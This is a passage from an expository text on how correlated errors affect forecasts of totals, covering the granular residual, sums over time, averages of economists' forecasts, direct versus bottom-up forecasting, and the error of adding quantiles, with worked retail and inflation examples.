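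Gabaix also looked for the effect in annual data from 1951 to 2008. For each of the 100 largest firms outside oil, energy and finance, he took the growth of sales per employee and subtracted the group's average. He then added up these differences, weighting each by the firm's sales relative to GDP. This sum, the "granular residual", and its values in the two previous years together explain about 35% of the variation in growth of GDP per head, after adjusting for the number of variables. Subtracting industry averages instead raises the figure to 48%. Gabaix summarises the share explained as about one-third.

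The 1970 strike at General Motors shows how to calculate one firm's effect on growth. The company's sales had been 2.5% of GDP, and its sales per employee grew 20.5 percentage points less than its industry's average. Multiplying the two gives 0.5% of GDP. Growth that year was 3 percentage points below its average, so the strike directly accounts for about a sixth of the shortfall. With the multiplier of 3 that Gabaix estimates from the data, it accounts for about half.

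The weak point is that, if growth follows the factor model, subtracting the average removes the common factor f only when every firm has the same loading. Otherwise, a large firm that reacts strongly to the state of the economy leaves part of f in the residual. Gabaix acknowledges that shocks to the whole economy could make large firms volatile, tries controls for firm size and industry, and still calls the results "provisional".

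Carlucio (2023), in *From Macro to Micro*, finds that the granular residual accounts for 40% of the variance of aggregate export growth. But the residual has a correlation of 0.55 with the exporters' average growth, which suggests that larger firms react more strongly to common shocks. Some of the 40% may therefore come from the common factor. Stella (2015), in *Firm Dynamics and the Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, uses a factor model of firms' sales to separate common shocks from firm-specific ones, and concludes that firm-specific shocks explain little of the fluctuations in American GDP growth.

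Gabaix's correlation figures don't rule out a large shared part in the variance of the total. He finds average correlations of 0.02 to 0.07 between the growth rates of the top 100 firms, depending on the measure, and infers that most firm-level variation is specific to the firm. That is true of a single firm, but it doesn't carry over to the total. If the 100 firms were equal in size, a correlation of 0.023 would make the shared part 70% of the variance of their total. With their actual, unequal sizes (combined sales of 29% of GDP and an h of 5.3%), the shared part is roughly 40% to 70%. This may be too high, because Gabaix's measure of correlation also picks up steady growth common to all firms.

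Correlation between firms can also come from the firms themselves. When a carmaker stops production, its suppliers lose orders. Gabaix describes a model with such links in which the common factor is a weighted sum of the shocks to individual firms. A factor model would then label a shock that began in one company as "shared". According to *Firms, Destinations, and Aggregate Fluctuations*, links between firms matter about three times as much for aggregate fluctuations as the direct effect of firm shocks.

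Another objection is that the largest firms are also the least volatile. Yeh (2021), in *Can an Individual Large Firm Impact the U.S. Business Cycle?*, used confidential census records of all American employers, whereas Gabaix's data cover only listed companies and include their sales abroad. Yeh found that volatility falls steeply with firm size. Simulations in which every firm has a volatility of 12% attribute about 35% of American fluctuations to firm-specific shocks, but making large firms less volatile reduces that share to at most 15%. The lower figure seems more credible for the direct effect, because Yeh's data are better and the result is very sensitive to the assumption about volatility.

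Comparisons between countries give mixed support to the idea that firm-specific shocks matter more where output is concentrated in large firms. di Giovanni and Levchenko (2012) show that shocks to large firms can help explain why smaller and more open economies are more volatile. But Lin and Pérez (2025), in *Do Firm-Level Shocks Generate Aggregate Fluctuations?*, find a significant effect in only three of six rich countries: the United States, Japan and Germany. The contribution of firm-specific shocks is negligible in Britain, France and Canada, even though output is more concentrated in large firms there. A large firm's error can dominate the total when output is concentrated, but whether it does also depends on the size of the error.

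How quickly the economy adjusts to shocks may also matter. In simulations reported in *Shock Propagation and Macroeconomic Fluctuations* (2026), shocks to large firms cause about a tenth as much aggregate volatility when the economy adjusts gradually as when it adjusts at once.

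## Sums over time and averages over forecasters

So far we have summed different series over the same period. Forecasters also sum one series over several periods, such as monthly sales over a year, and average several people's forecasts of one quantity, such as next year's inflation. The algebra is nearly the same, but the correlations differ. Two products in the thousand-product example have a correlation of 0.01, whereas the errors of two economists forecasting the same inflation rate may well have a correlation of 0.6.

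### A year's sales from monthly forecasts

In a random walk, each value equals the previous one plus an unpredictable shock. Suppose a product's monthly sales follow a random walk, with independent shocks that average zero and have a variance of 1. The best forecast for every future month is then the latest month's sales.

The first month's shock, ε₁, carries over into all later months. The forecast error is therefore ε₁ in month 1, ε₁ + ε₂ in month 2, and the sum of all twelve shocks in month 12. The error of the year's total is

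12ε₁ + 11ε₂ + … + 2ε₁₁ + ε₁₂

Since the shocks are independent, its variance is 12² + 11² + … + 2² + 1² = 650.

The monthly errors have variances of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 12, which add up to 78. The covariances between months add another 572, so the variance of the total is 650. A forecaster who treats the months as independent leaves out the covariances and gets a standard deviation of √78 = 8.8 instead of √650 = 25.5, which is too small by a factor of 2.9. If the monthly shock has a standard deviation of 10 units and the forecast is 100 units a month, the 95% interval for the year is 1,200 ± 500, but the independent calculation gives 1,200 ± 173.

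A cruder and even less accurate shortcut is to multiply the variance of the error one period ahead by the number of periods. Companies commonly do this, according to *Approximations for the Lead Time Variance*, a paper on stock control. Here it gives a variance of 12, which makes the standard deviation 7.4 times too small.

Over H months, the variance of the total is H(H + 1)(2H + 1)/6 and the variance ratio is (2H + 1)/3. The standard deviation grows faster than the total. A two-year forecast is twice as large as a one-year forecast, but its standard deviation is 70, or 2.7 times as large. By contrast, adding products exposed to one common factor increases the standard deviation at most in proportion to the number of products.

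Most sales records are steadier than a random walk. Graves (1997), in *A Single-Item Inventory Model for a Non-Stationary Demand Process*, covers the cases in between with a model in which only a fraction α of each shock is permanent. The variance of a total over L periods is then

σ² × [1² + (1 + α)² + (1 + 2α)² + … + (1 + (L − 1)α)²]

where σ² is the variance of a shock. With σ² = 1 and α = 0.2, the variance of a monthly error rises only from 1 in the first month to 1.44 in the twelfth. The twelve variances add up to 14.6, but the variance of the total is 58.6. Treating the months as independent still halves the standard deviation.

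Graves studied how much safety stock a company needs to cover demand above forecast during the lead time, the wait between placing an order and receiving it. If demand is independent from period to period, safety stock grows with the square root of the lead time. At an α of 0.2, the company needs 50% more stock than under independent demand for a lead time of six periods, and twice as much for ten. The model allows negative demand and assumes that errors are the same size at high and low sales, so these multiples are a rough guide at best for slow-selling products.

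### When the level is only an estimate

Errors in successive months can be correlated even if demand itself has no memory. Prak, Teunter and Syntetos (2017), in *On the Calculation of Safety Stocks when Demand is Forecasted*, consider a product whose demand varies independently around a constant mean μ with variance σ². The company doesn't know μ, so it estimates it from past sales and uses the estimate, m, as its forecast for each of the next L months. Each month's error is

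(demand − μ) + (μ − m)

The second bracket is the same every month. Adding up L months multiplies it by L, so

Var(total error) = Lσ² + L²Var(m)

This is the thousand-product formula, with months in place of products and the error in the estimated mean in place of f.

If m is the average of the last 12 months, its variance is σ²/12. The estimation error then accounts for about 8% of the variance of one month's error and half the variance of a 12-month total. Adding the monthly error variances gives 13σ² for the year, but the true variance is 24σ², so the standard deviation comes out 26% too small. Prak and colleagues found this mistake in inventory textbooks. In their calculations, the usual methods set safety stocks up to 30% too low, and the chance of avoiding a shortage fell up to 10% below its target.

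A longer record reduces the problem. With a 52-week average, the safety stock for a five-week lead time needs to rise by only 4%. But Prak and colleagues point out that mean demand usually stays constant for only a limited time, which explains why companies prefer short averages.

OTexts' *Prediction intervals for aggregates* recommends simulation. Its example fits a model to Australia's monthly gas production, generates 10,000 possible six-month futures and adds up each one. Because each future covers all six months, the totals reflect the correlation between months. But the futures all start from the same estimated level, so they leave out the error that Prak and colleagues describe.

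Correlation over time and correlation across series reinforce each other. Suppose the common factor f in the thousand-product example is a random walk with a monthly shock variance of 1, and the specific errors are independent from month to month. For a single product, f accounts for 1% of the variance of next month's sales but 35% of the variance of the year's sales (650 out of 1,838). For all thousand products together, it accounts for 99.8% of the variance of the year's sales.

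### Many forecasts of one quantity

Now suppose K economists forecast next year's inflation, and economist k's error is c + dₖ. The shared part, c, comes from events that none of them foresaw and from mistakes in the data they all used. The part dₖ comes from that economist's own model and judgement. The error of their average forecast is

c + (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_K)/K

Averaging leaves c as it is, because every forecast contains it. If the individual parts are uncorrelated with c and with each other, and each has variance Var(d), their sum has variance K × Var(d). Dividing the sum by K divides its variance by K², so

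Var(average error) = Var(c) + Var(d)/K

More forecasters shrink the second term towards zero but can't reduce the first.

Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, measured how quickly the gains from averaging more forecasters run out. They used the quarterly US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which began in 1968 and has had about 40 participants since 1990. For every quarter up to mid-2023, they drew a random group of forecasters and averaged its errors, then repeated this 30,000 times for each group size. The table gives their estimates for forecasts one quarter ahead.

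| | Output growth | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two forecasters' errors | 0.801 | 0.580 |
| Squared error of one forecaster | 1 | 1 |
| Average of 5 forecasters | 0.841 | 0.664 |
| Average of 15 forecasters | 0.815 | 0.608 |
| Limit as forecasters are added | 0.801 | 0.580 |

Most of the gain from averaging forecasters comes from the first five, and nearly all of it from the first ten. In forecasts of annualized growth, the standard deviation of the error falls from 4.3 percentage points for one forecaster to 3.9 for the average of forty. If their errors were independent, it would fall to 0.7, so the forty are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent forecasters.

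Averaging improves inflation forecasts more than growth forecasts because forecasters differ more in how they predict inflation. Diebold and colleagues link this to earlier research, which found that simple models of growth are hard to beat while inflation calls for a wider choice of models.

These figures describe the average group of each size. Diebold and colleagues show in a simulation that the best and worst groups can differ widely, so their result doesn't mean that a survey needs only five members. They also prove that the formula behind the table holds exactly for the average group even if forecasters differ in accuracy or some pairs are more alike than others, with the correlation defined as the average covariance divided by the average variance.

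### Agreement is weak evidence of accuracy

The difference between two economists' forecasts depends only on their individual errors, because c is the same for both and cancels. A narrow spread of forecasts therefore shows that Var(d) is small but doesn't measure Var(c). Forty economists who all expect inflation between 2.0% and 2.2% can all be wrong by about three percentage points. Diebold and colleagues estimate that the individual part accounts for only 20% of the variance of one forecaster's error for growth, and 42% for inflation.

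Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng turned this into a measure of uncertainty in 2010. For any set of forecasts, the average squared error equals the squared error of the average forecast plus the disagreement, which is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean. If inflation turns out to be 3% and three economists predicted 1%, 2% and 3%, their squared errors are 4, 1 and 0, which average 5/3. The average forecast of 2% has a squared error of 1, and the disagreement is 2/3. A typical forecaster's uncertainty is therefore the disagreement plus the variance of the shared shocks still to come. Lahiri and Sheng tested this on probability forecasts from the same American survey. They concluded that disagreement is a reliable proxy for uncertainty only to the extent that the forecasting environment is stable, and that its reliability also depends on how far ahead people forecast.

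Lahiri, Peng and Sheng (2021), in *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity*, applied the split to the survey's growth and inflation forecasts for 1991 to 2017. Errors one to five quarters ahead were larger for growth than for inflation, mainly because the shared shocks to growth were so large. This result depends on statistical estimates for the nearly 70% of possible forecasts that were missing.

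They argue that a policymaker should give the average forecast the same uncertainty as a typical single forecaster's, which means adding the disagreement among forecasters back in. One reason they give is that wide disagreement may signal an unusually uncertain future. That could justify wider bands in quarters when forecasters disagree more than usual. As a general rule, though, adding the disagreement overstates the error of the average, which can be estimated from its own past misses. Adding it raises the standard deviation from 3.9 to 4.3 points for growth and from about 1.5 to 1.9 for inflation, where the difference matters more.

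### Bands around a combined forecast

A more serious mistake is to treat the forecasters as independent. Magnus and Vasnev (2023) show in *On the uncertainty of a combined forecast* that ignoring positive correlation can make the confidence bands around a combined forecast far too narrow. They use this to explain why forecasts by the Bank of Japan and the European Central Bank are so often "misleadingly precise". Getting credible bands usually requires either estimating the correlation from past errors or assuming one above 0.7.

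The effect is so large because the correlation enters the calculation twice when the bands come from the spread of the forecasts alone. If the correlation is r, forecasts with an error variance of s² have an expected spread of only s²(1 − r), so the same spread implies a larger s² when r is high. The average of K forecasts then has a variance of

spread × [1 + (K − 1)r] / [K(1 − r)]

which grows without limit as r approaches 1. Suppose nine inflation forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points around their mean.

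| Assumed correlation | 95% band around the average forecast |
|---|---|
| 0 | ± 0.13 points |
| 0.3 | ± 0.29 |
| 0.5 | ± 0.41 |
| 0.7 | ± 0.61 |
| 0.9 | ± 1.18 |

The forecasts are the same in every row, but the band nearly doubles as the correlation rises from 0.7 to 0.9. A forecaster who relies on the spread therefore needs a good estimate of the correlation. Past errors of the average forecast, where they exist, are a safer basis than the spread because they include c.

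### One target or many

The forecasters in an average all predict the same quantity, so an analyst can choose how to weight them. Any weights that add up to 1 produce another forecast of the same inflation rate, and the analyst can drop a poor forecaster altogether. A retailer can't drop umbrellas from company sales just because they are hard to forecast. A product's specific error consists of real sales that change the total, whereas an economist's individual mistake has no effect on the inflation rate.

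In theory, the best weights follow from the covariance matrix of the forecasters' errors. Equal weights are best when every row of that matrix has the same sum, for example when all the variances are equal and all the correlations are equal. In practice, equal weights are hard to beat even when this condition fails. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, reviewed two decades of research and concluded that combining forecasts can improve accuracy substantially and that simple methods often do about as well as complex ones. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, attribute this to the need to estimate the "optimal" weights from past errors. Uncertainty in the estimates adds to the variance of the combined forecast, which may make it less accurate than a plain average.

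Better weights still leave most of c, but some of it may be predictable. If the average forecast was too low last quarter, it may well be too low again. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) proposes adding a fraction of the last combined forecast's error to the next combined forecast. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a fraction of about 0.5 often improves accuracy noticeably, and often by more than combining the forecasts did. The correction can't help with a shock that arrives after the forecast date, such as the pandemic in 2020, and it may push the next quarter's forecast the wrong way if the economy rebounds.

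## What predicts one series and what predicts the total

Data that greatly improve the forecast of one series may do almost nothing for the total, which other data may predict well even if they hardly help with any single series. Granger (1987), in *Implications of Aggregation with Common Factors*, worked this out for economic quantities such as employment and consumption, which are sums over huge numbers of firms or households. Common factors largely determine how such a sum behaves, even if they matter very little to any one household.

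Granger noted that the United States had more than 80 million households at the time. If their spending followed the same equation as the thousand products, f would account for 1% of the variance of one household's spending and 99.9999% of the variance of the national total. An economist who studies individual households will find that jobs and family size explain far more than f, and may leave f out. Granger also concluded that relationships between totals should be simpler than those for single households, because influences specific to each household cancel out in the total.

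The same goes for expectations. If each household forecasts its own spending from its private plans and news about the economy, the private plans largely cancel in the sum, and the forecast of the total mostly reflects the news.

### Two predictors for a thousand products

Suppose the retailer with a thousand products can buy one of two data sets. The first covers each product's promotions and competitors' prices. Using it cuts every specific variance from 99 to 49.5 and leaves the remaining specific errors uncorrelated. The second gives the value of f in advance.

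| | Variance, one product | Variance, total |
|---|---|---|
| Neither data set | 100 | 1,099,000 |
| Product data | 50.5 (−49.5%) | 1,049,500 (−4.5%) |
| Data on f | 99 (−1%) | 99,000 (−91%) |

A manager who orders stock for single products should buy the product data, and a finance director who budgets for the whole company should buy the data on f. Even a predictor that explained only 5% of the variance of f would lower the variance of the total by 50,000, slightly more than the product data do.

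Analysts who choose predictors one series at a time tend to reject the data on f. Suppose an analyst has a perfect record of f for the last 104 weeks and tests it against each product's sales. The true correlation is 0.1, about the same as the sampling error, so the test is significant at the usual 95% level for only about one product in six. The correlation between f and total sales is 0.95, so the effect of f on the total would be obvious from a few weeks of data.

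### How much of f can be forecast

Nobody sells a perfect predictor of f. Part of next week's f follows from what the retailer already knows, and the rest is a surprise. Suppose that

f next week = 0.8 × f this week + v

where v is a new shock with mean 0 and variance 0.36, independent of everything before it. The variance of f is then still 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.

If the retailer knows this week's f, it should add 0.8f to every product forecast. This cuts the variance of the total's error by 58%, from 1,099,000 to 1,000² × 0.36 + 99,000 = 459,000. No model can remove the 360,000 that comes from v, so the forecast interval and the safety stock have to account for it. If the retailer adds 0.8f but treats the remaining errors as independent, it will calculate a standard deviation of 315 units for the total instead of the true 677.

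The retailer can't observe f directly but can estimate most of it from total sales. Forecasting next week's total from this week's total alone gives an error variance of about 517,000, which is 53% below the original figure. One product's sales contain almost no information about f, since the correlation between its sales in successive weeks is 0.008. If the retailer forecasts each product from that product's own sales this week and adds up the forecasts, the error variance of the total is about 1,086,000, which is 1% below the original figure.

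### Three ways to forecast a total

Those last two calculations show two ways to forecast a total, directly from its own past and bottom-up. A third way is to forecast the total directly but include past values of its parts in the equation.

The retailer's products are all alike, which favours the direct forecast. Bottom-up does better when the parts behave differently and depend on their own pasts. Suppose inflation is the sum of two independent parts, services and energy, each with a variance of 1. Services inflation keeps 90% of its deviation from one month to the next, and energy inflation keeps none. If last month's total was one point above normal, a forecaster who sees only the total can't tell whether the rise came from services and will mostly last, or came from energy and won't. The best forecast from last month's total has an error variance of 1.60, compared with 2 for a forecast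 that ignores the past. Knowing last month's value for each part lowers it to 0.19 + 1 = 1.19.

In this example, adding separate forecasts of services and energy also gives 1.19, because each part depends only on its own past. If energy prices affected services prices a month later, an equation for the total that included both parts would capture the effect, but separate equations would not.

Economists have often compared forecasting a total directly with adding up forecasts of its components, using inflation and output data, and their results conflict. Cobb (2017), in *Joint Forecast Combination of Macroeconomic Aggregates and Their Components*, summarises the debate as "it depends on the problem at hand". Institutions that publish short-term forecasts usually work bottom-up anyway, because they have to explain the total. A central bank that forecasts 3% inflation, for example, will want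 to know how much of it comes from energy. Some forecasters make both kinds of forecast and then adjust them until they agree, which is called reconciliation.

### A criterion for choosing

Pesaran, Kumar and Pierse (1989), in *Econometric Analysis of Aggregation in the Context of Linear Prediction Models*, developed a criterion for choosing between one equation for the total and separate equations for the parts. It favours whichever has the smaller error variance for the total. With separate equations, that variance is the sum of all the cells of the covariance matrix of their errors. The forecaster should therefore use the separate equations if

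ΣᵢΣⱼ σ̂ᵢⱼ < σ̂²

where σ̂ᵢⱼ is the estimated covariance between the errors of equations i and j (the variance if i = j), and σ̂² is the estimated error variance of the single equation for the total. The estimates include a correction for the number of coefficients, since an equation with more coefficients fits past data better even if it predicts no better.

The criterion generalises an older one, by Grunfeld and Griliches, to allow for covariances between the errors. If the retailer added up only the error variances of its product-by-product forecasts, it would get about 100,000, a fifth of the direct forecast's 517,000, and conclude that the bottom-up forecast was better. With the covariances included, the bottom-up forecast's error variance is 1,086,000, about twice that of the direct forecast.

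Pesaran and colleagues applied the criterion to employment in 40 British industries, 23 of them in manufacturing. They also tested whether a single equation loses nothing by combining the industries, which would be true if every industry responded in the same way or if the mix of the explanatory variables across industries never changed. They firmly rejected this hypothesis for both manufacturing and the whole economy. By the prediction criterion, though, the single equation was marginally better for manufacturing, while the separate equations were much better for all 40 industries. So a single equation can be wrong about the individual industries and still predict their total slightly better, probably because it has fewer coefficients to estimate.

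### Putting the parts into the equation for the total

Hendry and Hubrich (2006), in *Forecasting Economic Aggregates by Disaggregates*, argue that in theory the best method is to forecast the total directly, using the past of its parts as well as its own. Because expected values add, forecasting the parts and summing them should give the same number as forecasting the total directly from the same information. Any gain comes from using the parts' past data, not from forecasting them separately. Since extra information can't make the best possible forecast worse, a forecast that uses the past of the total and its parts should be at least as good as one that uses the total's past alone.

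The method also saves work because the forecaster doesn't have to build a model for every part or predict the weights, which change every year in a price index. In one year of the data, the weight of unprocessed food in the euro-area index fell by almost 9%.

But "best possible" assumes the forecaster knows the true coefficients. Hendry and Hubrich tested the idea on monthly euro-area consumer prices from 1992 to 2001, divided into unprocessed food, processed food, industrial goods, energy and services. They re-estimated every model each month from January 1998 to December 2000 and forecast annual inflation up to a year ahead. The table gives the root mean squared errors, roughly the size of a typical miss, in percentage points.

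| Method | 1 month ahead | 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Total from its own past | 0.137 | 0.740 |
| Total from its own past and all the parts | 0.143 | 0.800 |
| Total from its own past and selected parts | 0.134 | 0.832 |
| Bottom-up, each part from its own past | 0.139 | 0.880 |
| Bottom-up, each part from the past of all the parts | 0.151 | 1.402 |

At one month, the results narrowly support the theory, provided that software first selects the useful variables. At 12 months, the forecast from the total's own past is the most accurate, and the bottom-up forecast with the most coefficients has almost twice its error. With only 36 forecasts at each horizon, Hendry and Hubrich did not test whether the differences were significant. When they extended the data to 2004, hardly any model that used information on the parts beat the forecast from the total's own past.

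The disagreement between theory and data may come from estimation error and changes in the economy. For example, the correlation between monthly changes in services prices and in the whole index was 0.71 in data up to January 1998 but 0.49 in data up to the end of 2001. A model with many coefficients fitted to the earlier pattern will be wrong about the later one.

Earlier work by Hubrich linked the poor bottom-up results to unexpected shocks that hit several components in the same direction, so that the errors did not cancel. This explains why the bottom-up errors were large, but not fully why they were larger than those of the other methods, because a shock that arrives after the forecast date changes the outcome and so adds the same amount to every method's error. Hendry and Hubrich (2011), in *Combining Disaggregate Forecasts or Combining Disaggregate Information to Forecast an Aggregate*,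 similarly conclude that parameter shifts at the time of the forecast affect how accurate the methods are but not how they rank, whereas estimation error and wrongly specified models do affect the ranking.

The American results in the 2006 paper depended on how far back the data went. Hendry and Hubrich compared 11 models that used food, industrial goods, services and energy prices. Some were factor models, which condense these prices into a few shared series. With data from 1990 onwards, none of the 11 beat a forecast based on the total's own past at predicting the total 12 months ahead. With data from 1980 onwards, all of them did, by 1.5% to 23.5%. Prices moved together more in the longer record, where a single factor explained 75% of the variation in the parts, compared with 57% from 1990.

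But the gain is smaller than it looks. The forecast from the total's own past had an error of 0.98 points when fitted to the longer record and 0.78 when fitted to the shorter, more recent one. The best of the 11 models had an error of 0.75, only 4% better than the latter, and a forecaster in 1997 would not have known which model to pick. The 2010 working-paper version of their later article gives more favourable evidence, with simulations and forecasts of American inflation before and after 1984 that support including the parts.

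### Bread, wine and the rate of inflation

Pesaran and Chudik (2014), in *Aggregation in large dynamic panels*, found a pattern close to Granger's in consumer prices. They used quarterly inflation from 1985 to 2004 for categories such as bread, wine and medical services, with 85 in Germany, 145 in France and 168 in Italy. For each category, they estimated an equation containing its past inflation, the past inflation of close substitutes (spirits and beer for wine, for example), the national average, and the average for its sector. The table shows how often the coefficients were statistically significant, which would happen about 5% of the time by chance alone.

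| | Germany | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own past | 80% | 66% | 76% |
| Close substitutes | 24% | 14% | 22% |
| Sector average | 19% | 19% | 16% |
| National average | 17% | 12% | 21% |

The shared influences show up more often than chance would explain, but only in a minority of categories, so an analyst working on a single category, such as the price of bread, would usually drop them. Pesaran and Chudik suggest that category-specific shocks dominate the single-category equations, which would make shared influences hard to detect there. The detection rates are close to the one product in six in the retailer's example, though partly by luck, since the two tests differ.

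They wanted to know why inflation is so persistent, meaning that a shock to the overall rate takes a long time to fade, although individual prices are fairly flexible. An earlier study of the same data by Altissimo, Mojon and Zaffaroni attributed much of this persistence to aggregation. When categories adjust at different speeds, their total can be more persistent than most of them.

Pesaran and Chudik calculated how quickly shocks would fade if each category depended only on its own past values and those of its substitutes. In all three countries, the calculated effect faded much faster than the actual response of total inflation, and in France and Italy it was soon close to zero. They conclude that the common factors must be persistent too, and that the differences between categories amplify this persistence. This helps forecasters, because a persistent factor can be partly forecast. The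 study does not identify what the factors are.

Pesaran and Chudik also simulated data to test whether individual series improve estimates of how a shock to the total plays out. With 200 series, 100 periods and one strong common factor, estimates that used the individual series had errors about 40% smaller over the first 12 periods than estimates from the total alone, and 65% smaller over the next 12. These figures are probably near the best case, because the equations allowed for the kind of links between neighbours that the simulated series had.

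### Small countries and euro-area growth

A country can be too small to affect a total much and still be useful for predicting it. Babii, Barbaglia and colleagues (2025), in *Nowcasting and aggregation*, tested this by nowcasting output growth in 19 euro-area countries, which means estimating growth in the current quarter before the official figure comes out. They used 64 economic and financial series, in the versions available at the time, and measures of the tone of about 2.5 million news articles.

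They compared direct nowcasts with weighted sums of country nowcasts. They estimated either a separate equation for each country or one equation for all the countries with shared coefficients. The table gives errors at the end of the quarter relative to a direct nowcast from euro-area data, so a value below 1 means a smaller error than that nowcast. All the country-based rows use weights fitted to past euro-area growth.

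| Method | 2016–2019 | 2016–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, euro-area data only | 1 | 1 |
| Direct, with data on the other countries added | 0.75 | 1.69 |
| 19 countries, separate equations | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| 19 countries, one pooled equation | 2.17 | 0.66 |
| Four largest countries, separate equations | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Four largest countries, one pooled equation | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The pooled equation for all 19 countries was the best of these in the period that includes the pandemic and by far the worst before it. More than 99% of the direct nowcast's squared error over the longer period came from the 12 quarters of 2020 to 2022, so the pooled equation's advantage essentially reflects one crisis. Adding country data to the equation for the total, the method Hendry and Hubrich recommend in theory, did worst over the longer period. Estimation error is again the likely cause, since there were hundreds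 of possible predictors and only a few dozen quarters of data.

Small countries helped, though not by much in normal times. Before the pandemic, separate equations for all 19 countries had errors 2% to 9% lower than separate equations for France, Germany, Italy and Spain alone, depending on how far ahead the nowcast was. Over the longer period, adding the other 15 countries lowered the pooled equation's errors by 5% to 18%.

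Babii and colleagues offer two reasons. More countries provide more data for estimating the shared coefficients, and small countries may also have better and earlier data. Belgium publishes timely business surveys, and its economy is closely tied to those of France and Germany, so its figures are an early signal about the whole area. Belgian data help because they are informative about f, regardless of Belgium's share of output. After 2020, the weight their method gave to the 15 smaller countries relative to the four largest roughly doubled, from 0.3 to 0.6.

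They also prove that adding up pooled country forecasts beats a direct forecast, because the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/(N²T) instead of 1/(NT), where N is the number of countries and T the number of periods. The proof assumes that the countries are independent, in which case the error that remains even with perfect coefficients also shrinks in proportion to 1/N. But euro-area countries are not independent, and the pandemic hit all of them at once, so the surprise in f stays in the total however many countries the forecaster includes.

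The theorem also allows for a bias when countries respond differently. In simulations with 20 countries, 100 periods and 50 predictors, separate equations had a mean squared error 14% higher than the pooled equation when all countries had the same coefficients, and 36% lower when the coefficients differed widely. A forecaster can't be sure in advance which case applies, so Babii and colleagues combined three nowcasts, from the pooled equation, the separate equations and a version for the four largest countries. The combined nowcast had errors 17% to 31% below those of the direct nowcast at every horizon, with and without the pandemic years.

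## What it costs to ignore the correlation

A retailer also has to judge how far off its forecast of total sales may be. Suppose its software gives a separate 95% interval for each of the thousand products. If the retailer adds up the variances behind those intervals, it treats the products as independent, and its interval for the total is about three times too narrow. If it instead adds up the limits of the intervals, which assumes the products are perfectly correlated, the interval for the total is nearly ten times too wide.

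### Adding the variances

Adding only the variances gives a standard deviation of √100,000 = 316 units for the total, instead of the true 1,048. If the errors are normal and the forecast is 50,000 units, the retailer will report a 95% interval of 50,000 ± 620, which contains only 45% of outcomes. The correct interval is 50,000 ± 2,055.

The mistake is worse for rare events.

| Sales below forecast by at least | Chance if products were independent | True chance |
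|---|---|---|
| 520 units | 1 in 20 | 1 in 3 |
| 977 units | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 6 |
| 1,503 units | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 13 |

With weekly forecasts, a finance director who ignores the correlation will expect a shortfall of 977 units once in 19 years but see one about nine times a year. Banks face the same problem when they estimate the chance of extreme losses on a portfolio of loans.

The loss of coverage depends only on the variance ratio. A nominal 95% interval covers 83% of outcomes at a variance ratio of 2, 67% at 4 and 45% at 10.99, the ratio for the thousand products. A retailer that compares its weekly totals with its intervals would notice within a couple of months, since more than half the totals would fall outside them. With one total a year, it could attribute the first few misses to bad luck.

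### Adding the limits

Each product's 95% interval is ± 19.6 units. Adding up a thousand of these intervals gives ± 19,600 for the total, which implies a standard deviation of 10,000. In practice no total will ever fall outside this interval, so nothing will look wrong. But the retailer will be preparing for sales as low as 30,400 units, even though sales below 46,000 should occur only about once in 15,000 weeks.

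Hu and Kang (2026), in *Coherence is not enough*, measured this error in data on Australian domestic tourism. They forecast the number of overnight trips to each of 76 regions one quarter ahead, for 28 quarters from 2011 to 2017. For each quarter, they calculated the national 95% quantile, the level that the number of trips should stay below 95% of the time. Adding the 76 regional quantiles always gave a figure about 3.2 million trips higher than the correct calculation from the same model. This gap was typically 160% of the full width of the correct 90% interval for the nation. The lower limit is off by the same amount in the other direction, so an interval made by adding the regional limits would be about 4.2 times as wide as the correct one. Both calculations use the same estimated errors and correlations, so the gap comes from adding the quantiles, not from the quality of the tourism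 model.

### When quantiles add up

The limits of a forecast interval are quantiles. For normal errors, a quantile is the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, such as 1.645 for the 95% quantile. When forecasts are summed, their means always add up, but their standard deviations add up only if every pair of errors has a correlation of 1.

For other distributions, the quantiles add up at every level only if the series are comonotonic, meaning that a single hidden quantity determines all of them and none of them ever falls when it rises. If you knew where one product's sales ranked among their possible outcomes, you would also know the rank of every other product's sales. The thousand products, with a correlation of 0.01, are far from comonotonic.

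If several series have finite expected values and are not comonotonic, the sum of their quantiles is too low at some levels. Imamura and Kato (2025) prove this in *A Note on Subadditivity of Value at Risks (VaRs)*. (Value at risk is the name banks use for a quantile of their losses.) The average of a quantity's quantiles over all levels is its expected value, and expected values add up whatever the correlation. So if the sum of the quantiles is too high at some levels, it has to be too low at others. For normal errors it is too high above the median and too low below it, so the interval is too wide at both ends.

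For products that rarely sell, the sum of their quantiles can be too low even at the 95% level. In an example from Hu and Kang, two independent products each have a 4% chance of selling one unit and otherwise sell none. The 95% quantile of each is zero. But the chance that neither sells is 0.96², or about 92%, so the total's 95% quantile is one unit. With a thousand such products, the quantiles still add up to zero, while expected sales are 40 units and the total's 95% quantile is about 50. Slow sellers are common. *End-to-end probabilistic hierarchical forecasting of large hierarchies via probabilistic top-down* (2026) notes that the median demand for a single item is often zero.

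Perfect correlation gives a total its largest possible variance, but not its largest possible quantile. Hu and Kang also consider two shops with average demands of 40 and 60 and somewhat lopsided distributions. The 95% quantile of their total is 140.7 if the shops are independent and 154.9, the sum of the two shops' quantiles, if they are perfectly correlated. Depending on how the demands are related, it can be anywhere from 114.0 to 166.4. It reaches the top of that range when both shops have their busiest 5% of weeks at the same time but, within those weeks, one shop's highest demand coincides with the other's lowest.

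The same mistake can happen when adding up one series over time. Some pretrained forecasting models, which learn from many series and then forecast new ones, produce a set of quantiles for each future day. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) explains that these are marginal forecasts and don't determine a joint forecast for the whole period. If daily errors are independent with a standard deviation of 10 units, the 90% quantile for the week's total is 34 units above the mean, but adding the seven daily 90% quantiles puts it 90 units above. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a drug sales forecasting system, therefore calls for either a method that captures the dependence or a separate check of the total's interval.

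### How much stock to hold

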